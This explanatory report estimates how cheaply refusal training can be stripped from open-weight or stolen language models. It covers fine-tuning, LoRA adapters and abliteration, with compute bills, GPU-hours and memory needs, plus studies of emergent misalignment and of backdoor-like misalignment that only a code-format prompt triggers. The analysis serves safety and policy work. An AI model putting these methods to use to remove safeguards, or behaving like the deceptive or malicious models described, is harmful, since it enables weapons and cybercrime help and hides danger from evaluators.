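# The falling cost of removing AI safeguards, and who can now produce an unaligned frontier model

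## What safeguards are and what it means to remove them

AI safeguards are the measures a developer takes to stop a language model from helping people do serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Some are trained into the model, and others are separate software that checks its inputs and outputs. Anyone who obtains a copy of the model can remove both, usually for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build. The cost of removal largely determines who can have a powerful AI system that refuses no requests.

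### Weights, training and refusal

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's output is wrong, so the trained weights hold everything the model has learned. Anyone who has the file containing the weights can run the model, copy it and train it further.

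A model does most of its learning in the main training run, or pretraining, when it processes trillions of words and word fragments. In shorter stages afterward, developers train it on example requests and answers (supervised fine-tuning), then reward the kinds of answer they prefer. Refusal training happens in these later stages. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it also refuses similar requests that weren't in its training data. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

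Developers then choose how to let people use the result. Outsiders can use a closed-weight model only through a website, app or programming interface that the developer controls, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and training pipeline, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework was produced jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself releases open-weight models. It stresses that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards.

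### Safeguards outside the weights

The developer of a closed model can put system-level safeguards around it, such as filters, monitoring and account controls. These run on the developer's own machines, so it can tighten or relax them at any time. For example, Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5 to the public with automatic checks on biology questions. When a check flags a question, the system sends it to Opus 5, an older and less capable model. At launch, this happened to almost every biology query. Anthropic later loosened the checks and cut the number of rerouted queries by about 85%, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*. The company can also close the accounts of people who misuse its models, as *Media Monitor* (2026) notes in a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

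None of these safeguards is in the weights, so they don't bind a person who runs the model elsewhere. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider it worthwhile for developers to publish filters alongside open-weight models, but they call such tools trivial for the user to disable. In fact, the user has to do extra work to switch the filter on. The safeguards also wouldn't bind a thief who copied the weights of a closed model.

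The developer also cannot see how people use the model, so it cannot watch for patterns of abuse or trace an incident to a user, and it cannot recall the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote, and OpenAI could not roll back those copies.

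Refusal training is therefore the main obstacle left for someone who holds the weights. It can sometimes be removed from closed models too, because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used such a service to remove a closed model's refusals. But a model modified this way stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still screen its use or shut it off.

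### Three things people call "unaligned"

The word "unaligned" covers at least three different kinds of model, and an estimate of cost goes wrong if it mixes them up.

The simplest example of a model without safeguards is one that no longer refuses harmful requests. It need not have harmful goals of its own. It will give an ordinary pasta recipe when asked for one, but it will also help with a crime if asked. This is the kind of unaligned model people mean when they talk about removing safeguards. Safeguards can also be removed by accident. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) starts from the finding that even fine-tuning a model on maths problems can break its refusals.

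A helpful-only model behaves in much the same way, but its developer made it on purpose and keeps it in-house. It follows instructions because it never had refusal training or has had that training removed. Developers use these models for safety testing, since a model that refuses to answer may look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the technical report released with the model, lists several helpful-only versions among those tested for catastrophic risks. Anthropic still used a helpful-only version when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on running influence campaigns. These models do not always comply fully. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) mentions in passing that OpenAI's helpful-only version of o3-mini still refused in some areas.

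The last kind is a model with harmful tendencies of its own, one that lies or proposes violence to a user who asked for neither. Researchers can now produce such a model deliberately, but they first came upon it as a side effect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without warning the user about them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they had chosen because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

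Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, supply the best evidence that a missing refusal and a harmful tendency are separate things. They put 44 probing questions to a helpful-only GPT-4o. It scored 7% on their measure of misalignment, all of it from a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and it showed no general malice. They then fine-tuned it on bad advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. Now it did become broadly malicious, and so did the ordinary GPT-4o with its refusal training intact, to a similar degree. Refusal training had neither protected the model nor made things worse. (When they used reinforcement learning on o3-mini instead, the helpful-only version came out worse.)

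Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how common the effect is by repeating the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models and scoring over a million answers. The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but among the open models only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it consistently. These were the large ones, with 671 billion and 235 billion weights. Asked to finish a sentence about being betrayed by a trusted person, a copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on sound code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. The misalignment appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned its coding task. In five of the seven cases, stopping early would have avoided it entirely while losing no more than a tenth of the task performance. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an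 avoidable training artefact.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that using harmless examples to repair a misaligned model often hides the problem instead of removing it. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 200 such examples were enough to bring a model back to normal. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave malicious answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked it to format its answer like code, the rate was 25%. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples did not eliminate the behaviour. A clean result on the usual tests is therefore weak evidence that a modified model has no harmful tendencies.

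All these experiments trained models on bad code or bad advice rather than on complying with harmful requests, so they do not show how often ordinary safeguard removal would have the same side effect. The helpful-only GPT-4o's 7% score suggests that the effect is far from automatic. Still, the two open models that reacted consistently were very large, and a careless modification of a near-frontier model could plausibly produce one that misleads its own user, which would be a defect for a criminal who wants reliable instructions.

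### Why removal costs so little

The usual explanation is that capability comes from the main training run and later training adds only a thin layer on top. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave early and much-quoted evidence for this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They worked with small artificial models whose abilities they knew exactly. For example, they took a model that could count how often a certain letter occurred in a string and fine-tuned it to count another letter. If the fine-tuning examples always contain five more of the new letter than of the old, the model can go on counting the old letter and add five. Jain and colleagues repeatedly found such shortcuts, which they named "wrappers". The original ability remained underneath, and it came back after a few steps of further training or when they deleted a small number of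 weights. If refusal is also a wrapper, removing it would take little work because nothing underneath needs rebuilding.

A letter-counter is much simpler than a frontier model, but later work on real language models has produced similar findings. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answer. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews further findings, including that refusal depends on a small fraction of a network's units. In November 2026, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* still described research on the inner workings of safety training as often suggesting that it is "shallow and localized".

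The most careful attempt to say what "thin" means is by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They ask how much information someone must add to a model before it does a task well. Write θ for the weights, T for the task and δ for the score to reach. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the score when it can use the weights:

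C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with θ on T ≥ δ }

The program's length includes any training examples or weight changes it needs. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the measurements are upper limits, but even these are very small compared with the terabytes of data used in pretraining. On their own, the pretrained models in the study scored below 30% on grade-school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much text as a short paragraph, raised the score of Olmo3, a model with 32 billion weights, to 72.2%.

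However, the study also shows that post-training makes a model's abilities much easier to reach. Before post-training, one small model needed a program of about six gigabytes to reach its best maths score. Afterwards, programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved the score. Anyone who downloads a finished model gets this benefit without doing the training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured maths, translation and instruction-following, but not refusal. They do propose judging open-weight releases the same way, by comparing how long a program a harmful task needs with and without the model. If the two lengths are close, publishing the weights has made the task little easier.

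There are good reasons to be cautious about the thin-layer account. Critics of the general hypothesis have shown that training on a handful of examples rarely brings a model to its best performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that some refusal behaviour looks modular, but finds no proof that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used, which makes it harder to separate a main training run that supplies ability from later stages that shape behaviour.

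Removal is cheap however this question is settled. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a case in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. The thin-layer account helps explain why the cost was so low. It also suggests that removing a model's refusals will not bring out something the model never learned because the developer kept it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a defence on that idea in *Deep Ignorance*.

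### Two ways to get an unaligned frontier model

Someone who wants an unaligned frontier model can train one and leave out the refusal training, or take an existing model and remove its refusals. A rational buyer picks whichever is cheaper, so the price is roughly

min ( cost of training a model, cost of obtaining weights + cost of removing refusals )

The first term runs to hundreds of millions of dollars. For an open-weight model, obtaining the weights costs almost nothing, and the whole second term can then be many thousands of times smaller than the first. As long as that holds, cheaper training barely affects the price, which depends mainly on how good the best available weights are and how much effort it takes to remove their safeguards.

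Open models are close to the frontier but not at it. In October 2026 the top eight models on one widely used ranking were all closed, and the open ones trailed by a few months, according to *Media Monitor*. A year earlier, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had put the lag at under a year and shrinking. Someone can therefore get an unaligned model close to the frontier by modifying a downloaded one, but getting one at the frontier requires stealing a closed model or using its developer's fine-tuning service. If the stolen model were a helpful-only version, it would have no refusals to remove.

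Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and skill to fine-tune and run that the risk at the frontier lies mostly with well-resourced actors. But they add that only one such actor has to modify a model, because everyone else can then download the result.

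## How to estimate the cost of removal and judge the result

Most published figures for removing a model's refusals, including the one for Llama 2 in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cover only computing. Someone starting from nothing also has to pay for data, skilled labour, failed attempts and testing, and needs hardware with enough memory to hold the model. An analyst who treats the published figure as the full cost will overestimate how many people could do it.

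### What belongs on the bill

Compute is the easiest item to price. Its cost is the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI processor) multiplied by the hourly rent, which varies a good deal. In 2026 Anthropic removed the refusals of GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model from Z.AI, using about 2,200 GPU-hours. Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) puts the bill at roughly $4,400, or $2 an hour. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a project on filters for AI agents, priced an older type of processor at $4 an hour. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), a study of automated ways to find weaknesses in models, used a service that charged $6.25 an hour. At that rate the GLM-5.3 work would have cost $13,750. Comparing GPU-hours is safer than comparing dollars, although a new processor does more work in an hour than an old one.

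Supervised fine-tuning also needs example requests with compliant answers, which a person or a paid model has to write. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* required copies of two open-weight models with weakened refusals. For Gemma 4 31B, the researchers spent about $16 generating the examples and $9 on training. For gpt-oss-120b, they spent $5 and $4. Counting only the training run would have missed over half the spending in both cases. Data costs less for grader-driven reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers, and for abliteration, a direct edit of the weights, because neither needs example answers.

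None of these bills includes wages. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, 44 hours of a specialist's work would cost as much as the whole compute bill for GLM-5.3. Labour costs also vary more between actors than anything else on the list. A hobbyist may count the time as free, while a criminal group without a specialist has to find one.

Failed attempts can cost more than the run that succeeds. *MAS-Guard* reports that its main experiments cost about $14,000 in processor time and model fees, and that the total was about $80,000 with development runs and side experiments included. That project had nothing to do with removing refusals, so the nearly sixfold difference doesn't carry over directly. A more direct estimate for GLM-5.3 comes from Vonk, who says Anthropic thinks a team that had done such work before would need about 600 GPU-hours. If so, nearly three-quarters of the 2,200 hours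 were needed because the team was new to the work. The better estimate is 2,200 hours for a capable newcomer and 600 for a group that modifies every new release.

Testing costs money each time, because a person or an AI has to read the answers. In the later experiments of *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, an AI judge cost $6 to $15 a run. Training the two weakened models had cost $9 and $4.

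Finally, the processors have to hold the whole model at once, however short the job. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news report, gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for that model. Two 80-gigabyte data-centre processors couldn't hold it, and modifying a model by training usually takes more memory than running it. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, ran into this limit on a server with eight high-end processors. Their standard software could modify models of up to about 300 billion weights, so they had to build a separate setup for a Llama model with 405 billion. Anyone can rent such a server, so the memory requirement adds little to the cost, but it rules out an ordinary home computer.

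### Estimating compute from the number of tokens

When nobody has published a bill, an analyst can estimate the compute with a standard rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. N is the number of active parameters, meaning the weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) it trains on. The six is roughly the number of operations each active weight requires per token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weight afterwards takes about four more.

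The estimate should count only active parameters, because many large models use only a few of their parts for any given token. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.3, gives a total of 744 billion parameters, but only 40 billion are active, according to besthub.dev's *Inside GLM-5*. An estimate based on the total would be almost 19 times too high. gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion parameters per token, which probably helps explain why it was cheaper to modify than the much smaller Gemma model.

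Take a model with 40 billion active parameters. Fine-tuning it on one million tokens takes

6 × (4×10^10) × 10^6 = 2.4×10^17 FLOP

and training it from scratch on 20 trillion tokens takes

6 × (4×10^10) × (2×10^13) = 4.8×10^24 FLOP.

The fine-tuning needs one part in 20 million (5×10^-8) of the training run's compute. The assumptions behind this ratio are realistic. GLM-5 was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 6.8×10^24 FLOP. A million tokens is a generous allowance for fine-tuning on a few dozen short examples, even over several passes.

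The number of parameters cancels out of the ratio of removal cost to training cost, leaving fine-tuning tokens divided by training tokens. A bigger model therefore costs more to modify, but only in proportion to what it cost to train. The ratio also falls whenever developers train on more data, even if removal costs the same, so a falling ratio is not evidence that removal is getting cheaper in dollars.

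The rule is rough. Training a LoRA adapter, a small file of changes to the weights, can skip part of the correction step, so it takes closer to four operations per weight than six. The rule also ignores some computation that grows with the length of the text. Neither of these comes close to explaining the difference between this estimate and a real bill.

### Why real bills are far larger

A busy data-centre processor might manage 4×10^14 FLOP per second during training. At that speed, the million tokens of fine-tuning would take one processor ten minutes and cost about 33 cents at $2 an hour. The 2,200 GPU-hours that Anthropic used on GLM-5.3 could supply

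2,200 × 3,600 × (4×10^14) ≈ 3×10^21 FLOP

which is about 13,000 times as much. Even the 600 hours of a practised team would supply 3,600 times as much.

The two figures are for different methods. The million tokens are for supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic used abliteration, which involves no ordinary training run, so the rule doesn't apply to it. The figure of 3×10^21 is the number of operations the processors could have done in that time, though they probably did far fewer.

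Vonk doesn't break down the 2,200 hours, but trial and checking probably took up most of them. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026), a study of which parts of a network produce refusals, does give a breakdown. The full procedure took eight or nine hours on the smaller models and about 23 hours on one with 24 billion weights. Testing took the most time in every case, because the model had to write out full answers for each candidate change and a second model had to judge them.

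Generating answers also uses the hardware inefficiently. A model produces one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to fetch the active weights from memory, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. The renter pays for that idle time, and for the hours spent loading the model or debugging. A large model adds to the cost because it occupies several processors at once. Four lost hours on an eight-processor server come to 32 GPU-hours, nearly 200 times the ten minutes in the calculation above.

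Reinforcement learning has a similar cost pattern, because the model must write answers before they can be scored. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used it for a harmless purpose, teaching models to write answers of a suitable length. A run on a model with only 4 billion weights took 160 to 240 GPU-hours, and a run on the larger GLM-4.7-Flash took 576 to 864. Runs that taught the model to be briefer generally took less time. Some experiments also used two extra processors to run the grader. The researchers trained GLM-4.7-Flash only once per configuration because of the expense, and someone removing refusals from a very large model would have the same reason to do few repeat runs.

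All this greatly increases the compute needed, but the total is still far less than training requires. In the worked case, 3×10^21 FLOP is about one part in 1,500 of the compute used for the original training run. For a first attempt at a large model, that is a more sensible planning figure than one part in 20 million.

### Measuring whether removal worked

A cost estimate is useful only alongside a measure of the result, since some cheap modifications leave many refusals in place and others damage the model. The simplest measure of success is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Judged compliance is a stricter measure, in which a person or a second model reads each answer and decides whether it does what the request asked. Testers separately check how much capability the model has kept, usually with questions the original model would also have answered.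 For GLM-5.3, Vonk reports that refusals of clearly harmful requests fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no drop in performance on science questions.

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, combined compliance and capability in a single number. They call it effective dangerous capability, a model's capacity to give accurate and usable help with harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capacity between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. They knew of no benchmark that measures it directly. Such a benchmark would need dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing it would be a risk in itself. They therefore estimated it as

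effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy × compliance

The accuracy figure comes from nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions test knowledge related to weapons and hacking but seem harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The compliance figure comes from 1,111 openly harmful requests, and an AI judge decides whether the model complied.

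They tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They measured each model as released, after fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples, and, where possible, after abliteration. Abliteration failed on the smallest Qwen model, and they could not produce a good abliterated version of the largest Llama model.

In biology, for example, the largest Llama as released got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right but complied with only 3% of the harmful requests, which gives 0.85 × 0.03 ≈ 0.03. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was still 85% but its compliance rose to 80%, which gives 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The safety gap is the difference, 0.65.

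| Model | As released | After fine-tuning | After abliteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57 × 0.02 = 0.01 | 0.57 × 0.58 = 0.33 | 0.56 × 0.67 = 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 × 0.03 = 0.02 | 0.67 × 0.70 = 0.47 | 0.66 × 0.85 = 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 × 0.00 = 0.00 | 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 | 0.74 × 0.98 = 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.15 | 0.82 × 0.78 = 0.64 | 0.82 × 0.99 = 0.81 |
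| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.03 | 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 | no usable version |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.50 | 0.67 × 0.79 = 0.53 | 0.65 × 0.92 = 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 × 0.43 = 0.32 | 0.75 × 0.98 = 0.74 | 0.74 × 0.99 = 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.81 × 0.20 = 0.16 | 0.82 × 0.95 = 0.78 | 0.81 × 1.00 = 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 × 0.21 = 0.18 | 0.84 × 0.92 = 0.77 | 0.84 × 0.98 = 0.82 |

*Accuracy × compliance on biology, calculated from the results of Dombrowski and colleagues.*

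Removing the safeguards barely changed the accuracy of any model in the table, which fits the thin-layer account of refusal training.

In Dombrowski and colleagues' table, dangerous capability after removal rises with model size almost throughout. The safety gap is less regular, although they conclude that it widens as models grow. With fine-tuning, the gap is 0.53 for the 8-billion-weight Llama and 0.49 for the 70-billion one, because the larger model already complied with 18% of the requests before fine-tuning. In the Qwen family, the gap after abliteration grows from about 0.1 at 1.5 billion weights to about 0.65 at 72 billion, but more than half of that growth comes from the larger models refusing better to begin with. An analyst judging how dangerous a modified model is should therefore use the score after removal. The gap shows how much a developer would miss by testing only the released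 version.

The study also tested accidental removal by fine-tuning the models on ordinary conversations with only safe answers, many of which were refusals. After training on 1,000 of these conversations, the largest Llama model complied with 77% of the harmful biology requests. A company could publish a model like that without realising it had removed the safeguards, and anyone could then download the altered model at no cost.

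Multiplying accuracy by compliance is crude because it assumes that the model is equally accurate on the requests it accepts and the ones it refuses. Suppose a model complies with half of all requests and can correctly answer 80% of all requests. The product is 0.40, but the share of requests that get a compliant and correct answer could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.50. Dombrowski and colleagues add that the measure may overstate the danger if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless stand-ins. Guessing also inflates the score, since the multiple-choice questions have four options and a model that guessed every answer and never refused would score about 0.25.

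Both model families date from 2024 and had ordinary refusal training, with no special protection against tampering, so the numbers don't show what would happen to a model whose developer had tried to make removal difficult.

### How a test can give the wrong answer

The simplest way to count refusals is to search the answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help". This can miscount an answer as a refusal when the model apologises and then gives full instructions, or as compliance when it changes the subject or writes gibberish. False compliance is the more likely error after a clumsy modification, because a damaged model may no longer write coherently enough to refuse. A low refusal rate based on keywords is therefore weak evidence that the modified model is useful.

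An AI judge does better, but it still makes mistakes, and accurate judges are expensive. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI judges on a different job, deciding whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 69.7% of the hard cases, and judging the full set of cases once cost about $100. The best judge costing under $3 was right on 57.0% of the hard cases, and the cheapest on less than 50%. The affordable judges were either weak or consistently too lenient. A lenient judge would overstate the success of removal because it would credit the model with help it hadn't given.

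Classifiers built to recognise harmful text have a simpler task but still make mistakes. *GLiGuard* (2026) compared several on F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and reaches 100 for a perfect classifier. The best averaged 89.4 at recognising harmful requests. One of the largest did substantially worse than several smaller ones, so a larger classifier is not necessarily more accurate. Such mistakes can affect a test before any model has answered a question. For example, Dombrowski and colleagues had an AI model write their harmful requests and used a classifier to discard the safe ones. Any harmless requests it failed to discard would make a tested model look more compliant with dangerous requests than it is.

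A compliant answer can also be useless. Researchers have studied this mainly with jailbreaks, which are prompts or other tricks that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures the loss by making a model refuse questions that have known answers, such as grade-school maths problems. The researchers then jailbreak it and compare its answers with those of the original model:

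jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

"The Jailbreak Tax" measures the share of a model's original accuracy that is lost when it is jailbroken. It counts only the answers where the jailbreak worked, so that remaining refusals aren't mistaken for lost ability. If the original model gets 80% of the questions right and the jailbroken one gets 60%, the tax is 25%.

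The same calculation works for a model with altered weights. In the Safety Gap study, Dombrowski and colleagues also had an AI judge rate the models' answers to harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples lowered the score of the 8-billion-weight Llama from 93% to 70%, a loss of about a quarter. The score of the 405-billion-weight Llama fell only from 97% to 92%, a loss of about a twentieth. Abliteration barely lowered the Llama models' scores. The damage measured in small models can therefore be greater than the damage removal would do to a large one.

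The multiple-choice test did not detect any of this. The 8-billion-weight Llama scored 73% both before and after fine-tuning. For each question, the researchers looked only at which letter the model rated most likely. This keeps refusals out of the accuracy score, but a model can keep the same score after losing some of its ability to write a good answer, and a person who wants instructions needs the written answer.

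Some results are hard to interpret without a figure from before the change. The smallest Qwen model's compliance with harmful biology requests fell from 74% as released to 51% after fine-tuning. The 51% alone would suggest that fine-tuning had partly succeeded in removing the safeguards.

The scoring rule can affect a benchmark score as much as the model does. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's assessment, in which GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave it 61.1% on the same benchmark, and KIberblick quotes 54.4 from Z.AI, the model's developer. According to Vonk, most of the difference between the first two scores arises because Anthropic counted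 only complete attacks in single attempts, while the Center took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit. Someone who compared a modified model's score under one rule with the original's score under another could wrongly conclude that removing the safeguards had destroyed most of its ability or multiplied it several times over.

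## What supervised fine-tuning and shared adapters have cost

Researchers have published more cost figures for supervised fine-tuning, which here means training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, than for any other way of removing refusals. The figures range from 20 cents to about $500, but they include different expenses, and some of the lowest exclude the cost of most of the work.

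### The early bills

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how few harmful examples are enough to undo a model's safety training. They put 330 harmful requests to the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. As released, the model scored a 5 on 0.3% of the requests. After training on 10 harmful examples the figure was 50%, and after 50 or 100 it was 80%. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service cost less than $0.20 and raised its figure from 1.8% to 89%.

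Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, tried to remove safeguards more thoroughly from the 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat. They trained it on about 18,000 question-and-answer pairs, which Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, described as low-quality. The training cost less than $200 at $1.50 per GPU-hour, so it took at most 133 GPU-hours. On a set of 520 harmful requests, refusals fell from 99% to 2%.

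That count relied on stock phrases, so Gade and colleagues also hired three contractors to read answers to 783 other requests without knowing which model had written them. The modified model followed about 99.5% of the requests in most categories and 90% of those for hate speech. It did slightly worse than the original on most of eight capability tests. At the same hourly rate, the main training run for the 13-billion-weight model would have cost about $553,000, some 2,800 times the $200 spent on modifying it. The $200 covers only processor time, not the contractors' pay or the researchers' hours.

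Gade and colleagues write that they spent less than $200 on BadLlama even without adapters or similar shortcuts, but Volkov describes the same project as adapter training. Until someone settles this, BadLlama is poor evidence for the cost of full fine-tuning.

The under-$200 figure for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 comes from *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023). It is the most complete of the early cost figures because it covers generating the training data as well as renting one processor. The data consisted of about 5,000 pairs and was of higher quality than BadLlama's. The original model refused 744 of the 783 requests (95%) and the modified one refused 5 (0.6%), a count that includes refusals found by a human reader. The modified model scored 63% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 62% for the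 original. Refusals also largely disappeared on 103 requests about copyright, which the training data hadn't covered, so someone removing safeguards doesn't need an example of every kind of request.

Volkov, of Palisade Research, then repeated the exercise on Llama 3. The 8-billion-weight version took five minutes on one processor and cost less than $0.50. The 70-billion-weight version took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. Its compliance with requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs rose from 7% to 96%, and with requests about cybercrime from 39% to 100%. Volkov says these figures count attempts to answer, regardless of their quality.

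Most capability scores moved by only a few points, which may be noise, since Volkov used shortened versions of the tests. Grade-school maths scores fell more, from 92% to 87% for the larger model and from 76% to 68% for the smaller one. Dombrowski and colleagues also found greater damage to small models on trivia questions.

The $2.50 is the price of a repeat run, since Badllama 3 was the third project in a series and Volkov reused the training data from the first two. The $200 reported by Lermen and colleagues is more realistic for a first attempt on a 70-billion-weight model, though it still leaves out wages.

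### Kimi K2.5

All those models are now far behind the frontier. The most useful recent cost figure is for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (April 2026) reports that less than $500 of compute and about ten hours of expert work cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5%.

Unlike the earlier costs, this one was reported with the hours of labour. At an illustrative $100 an hour, the ten hours would cost $1,000, which brings the total to under $1,500, and most of that may be wages. Cheaper processors would hardly lower the total. The ten hours were worked by an expert, and there is no good way to estimate from them how long a beginner would need.

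Kimi K2.5 has about 14 times as many weights as the largest Llama 2, but the upper limit on its compute cost is only two and a half times as high. This is probably partly because it uses only about 32 billion weights for each token, fewer than half as many as Llama 2 70B. But all trillion weights have to fit in memory, and even at half a byte each they take up 500 gigabytes, which requires at least seven 80-gigabyte processors. At $2 an hour per processor, a rented server with eight costs $16 an hour, so $500 would pay for about 31 hours, enough for several attempts if each run is short.

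The remaining 5% of refusals may not be much of an obstacle. When Gade and colleagues let BadLlama answer each request twice, its refusals dropped from 2.1% to 0.4%, and with three tries they dropped to zero. If Kimi K2.5 behaves the same way, a user who meets a refusal can ask again. But the 5% is an average. If the remaining refusals are concentrated in one subject, such as biological weapons, the model could still refuse most requests on that subject, and asking again might not help.

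At $2 an hour, the Kimi K2.5 budget would buy at most 250 GPU-hours, about a ninth of what Anthropic used on GLM-5.3. The teams used different methods and probably tested their results to different standards, so this difference is weak evidence of which method is cheaper. The two cases suggest that removing safeguards from a near-frontier open-weight model costs hundreds to a few thousand dollars in compute.

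### Why adapters lower the cost

Much of a model consists of large grids of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in them. A LoRA adapter leaves the original matrix W alone and adds a correction built from two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + B × A

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is a small number called the rank. The adapter therefore holds r × (d + k) numbers, while the full matrix holds d × k.

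Take a square matrix 8,192 wide and an adapter of rank 16:

full matrix: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 numbers

adapter: 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 numbers

The adapter is 0.4% of the size of the matrix. For a square matrix the share is 2r/d, so it shrinks as models get wider. At a width of 2,048 it would be 1.6%. *Heirloom* (2026), a study of personalised models on phones, gives a real example for a small model with 1.7 billion weights. The rank-16 adapter holds 17.4 million numbers, about 1% of the model's total, and takes up 35 megabytes.

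Adapters mainly save memory. During training, the processor must store extra information for every weight it is adjusting, such as the size and direction of recent corrections. Volkov cites more than 780 gigabytes for fully fine-tuning a 65-billion-weight model, which is 12 bytes per weight and would fill ten 80-gigabyte processors. With an adapter, only the adapter's own weights need this extra storage, and the model's frozen weights can be stored in compressed form. This allowed Lermen and colleagues to fit a 70-billion-weight model into 70 to 80 gigabytes and fine-tune it on one processor.

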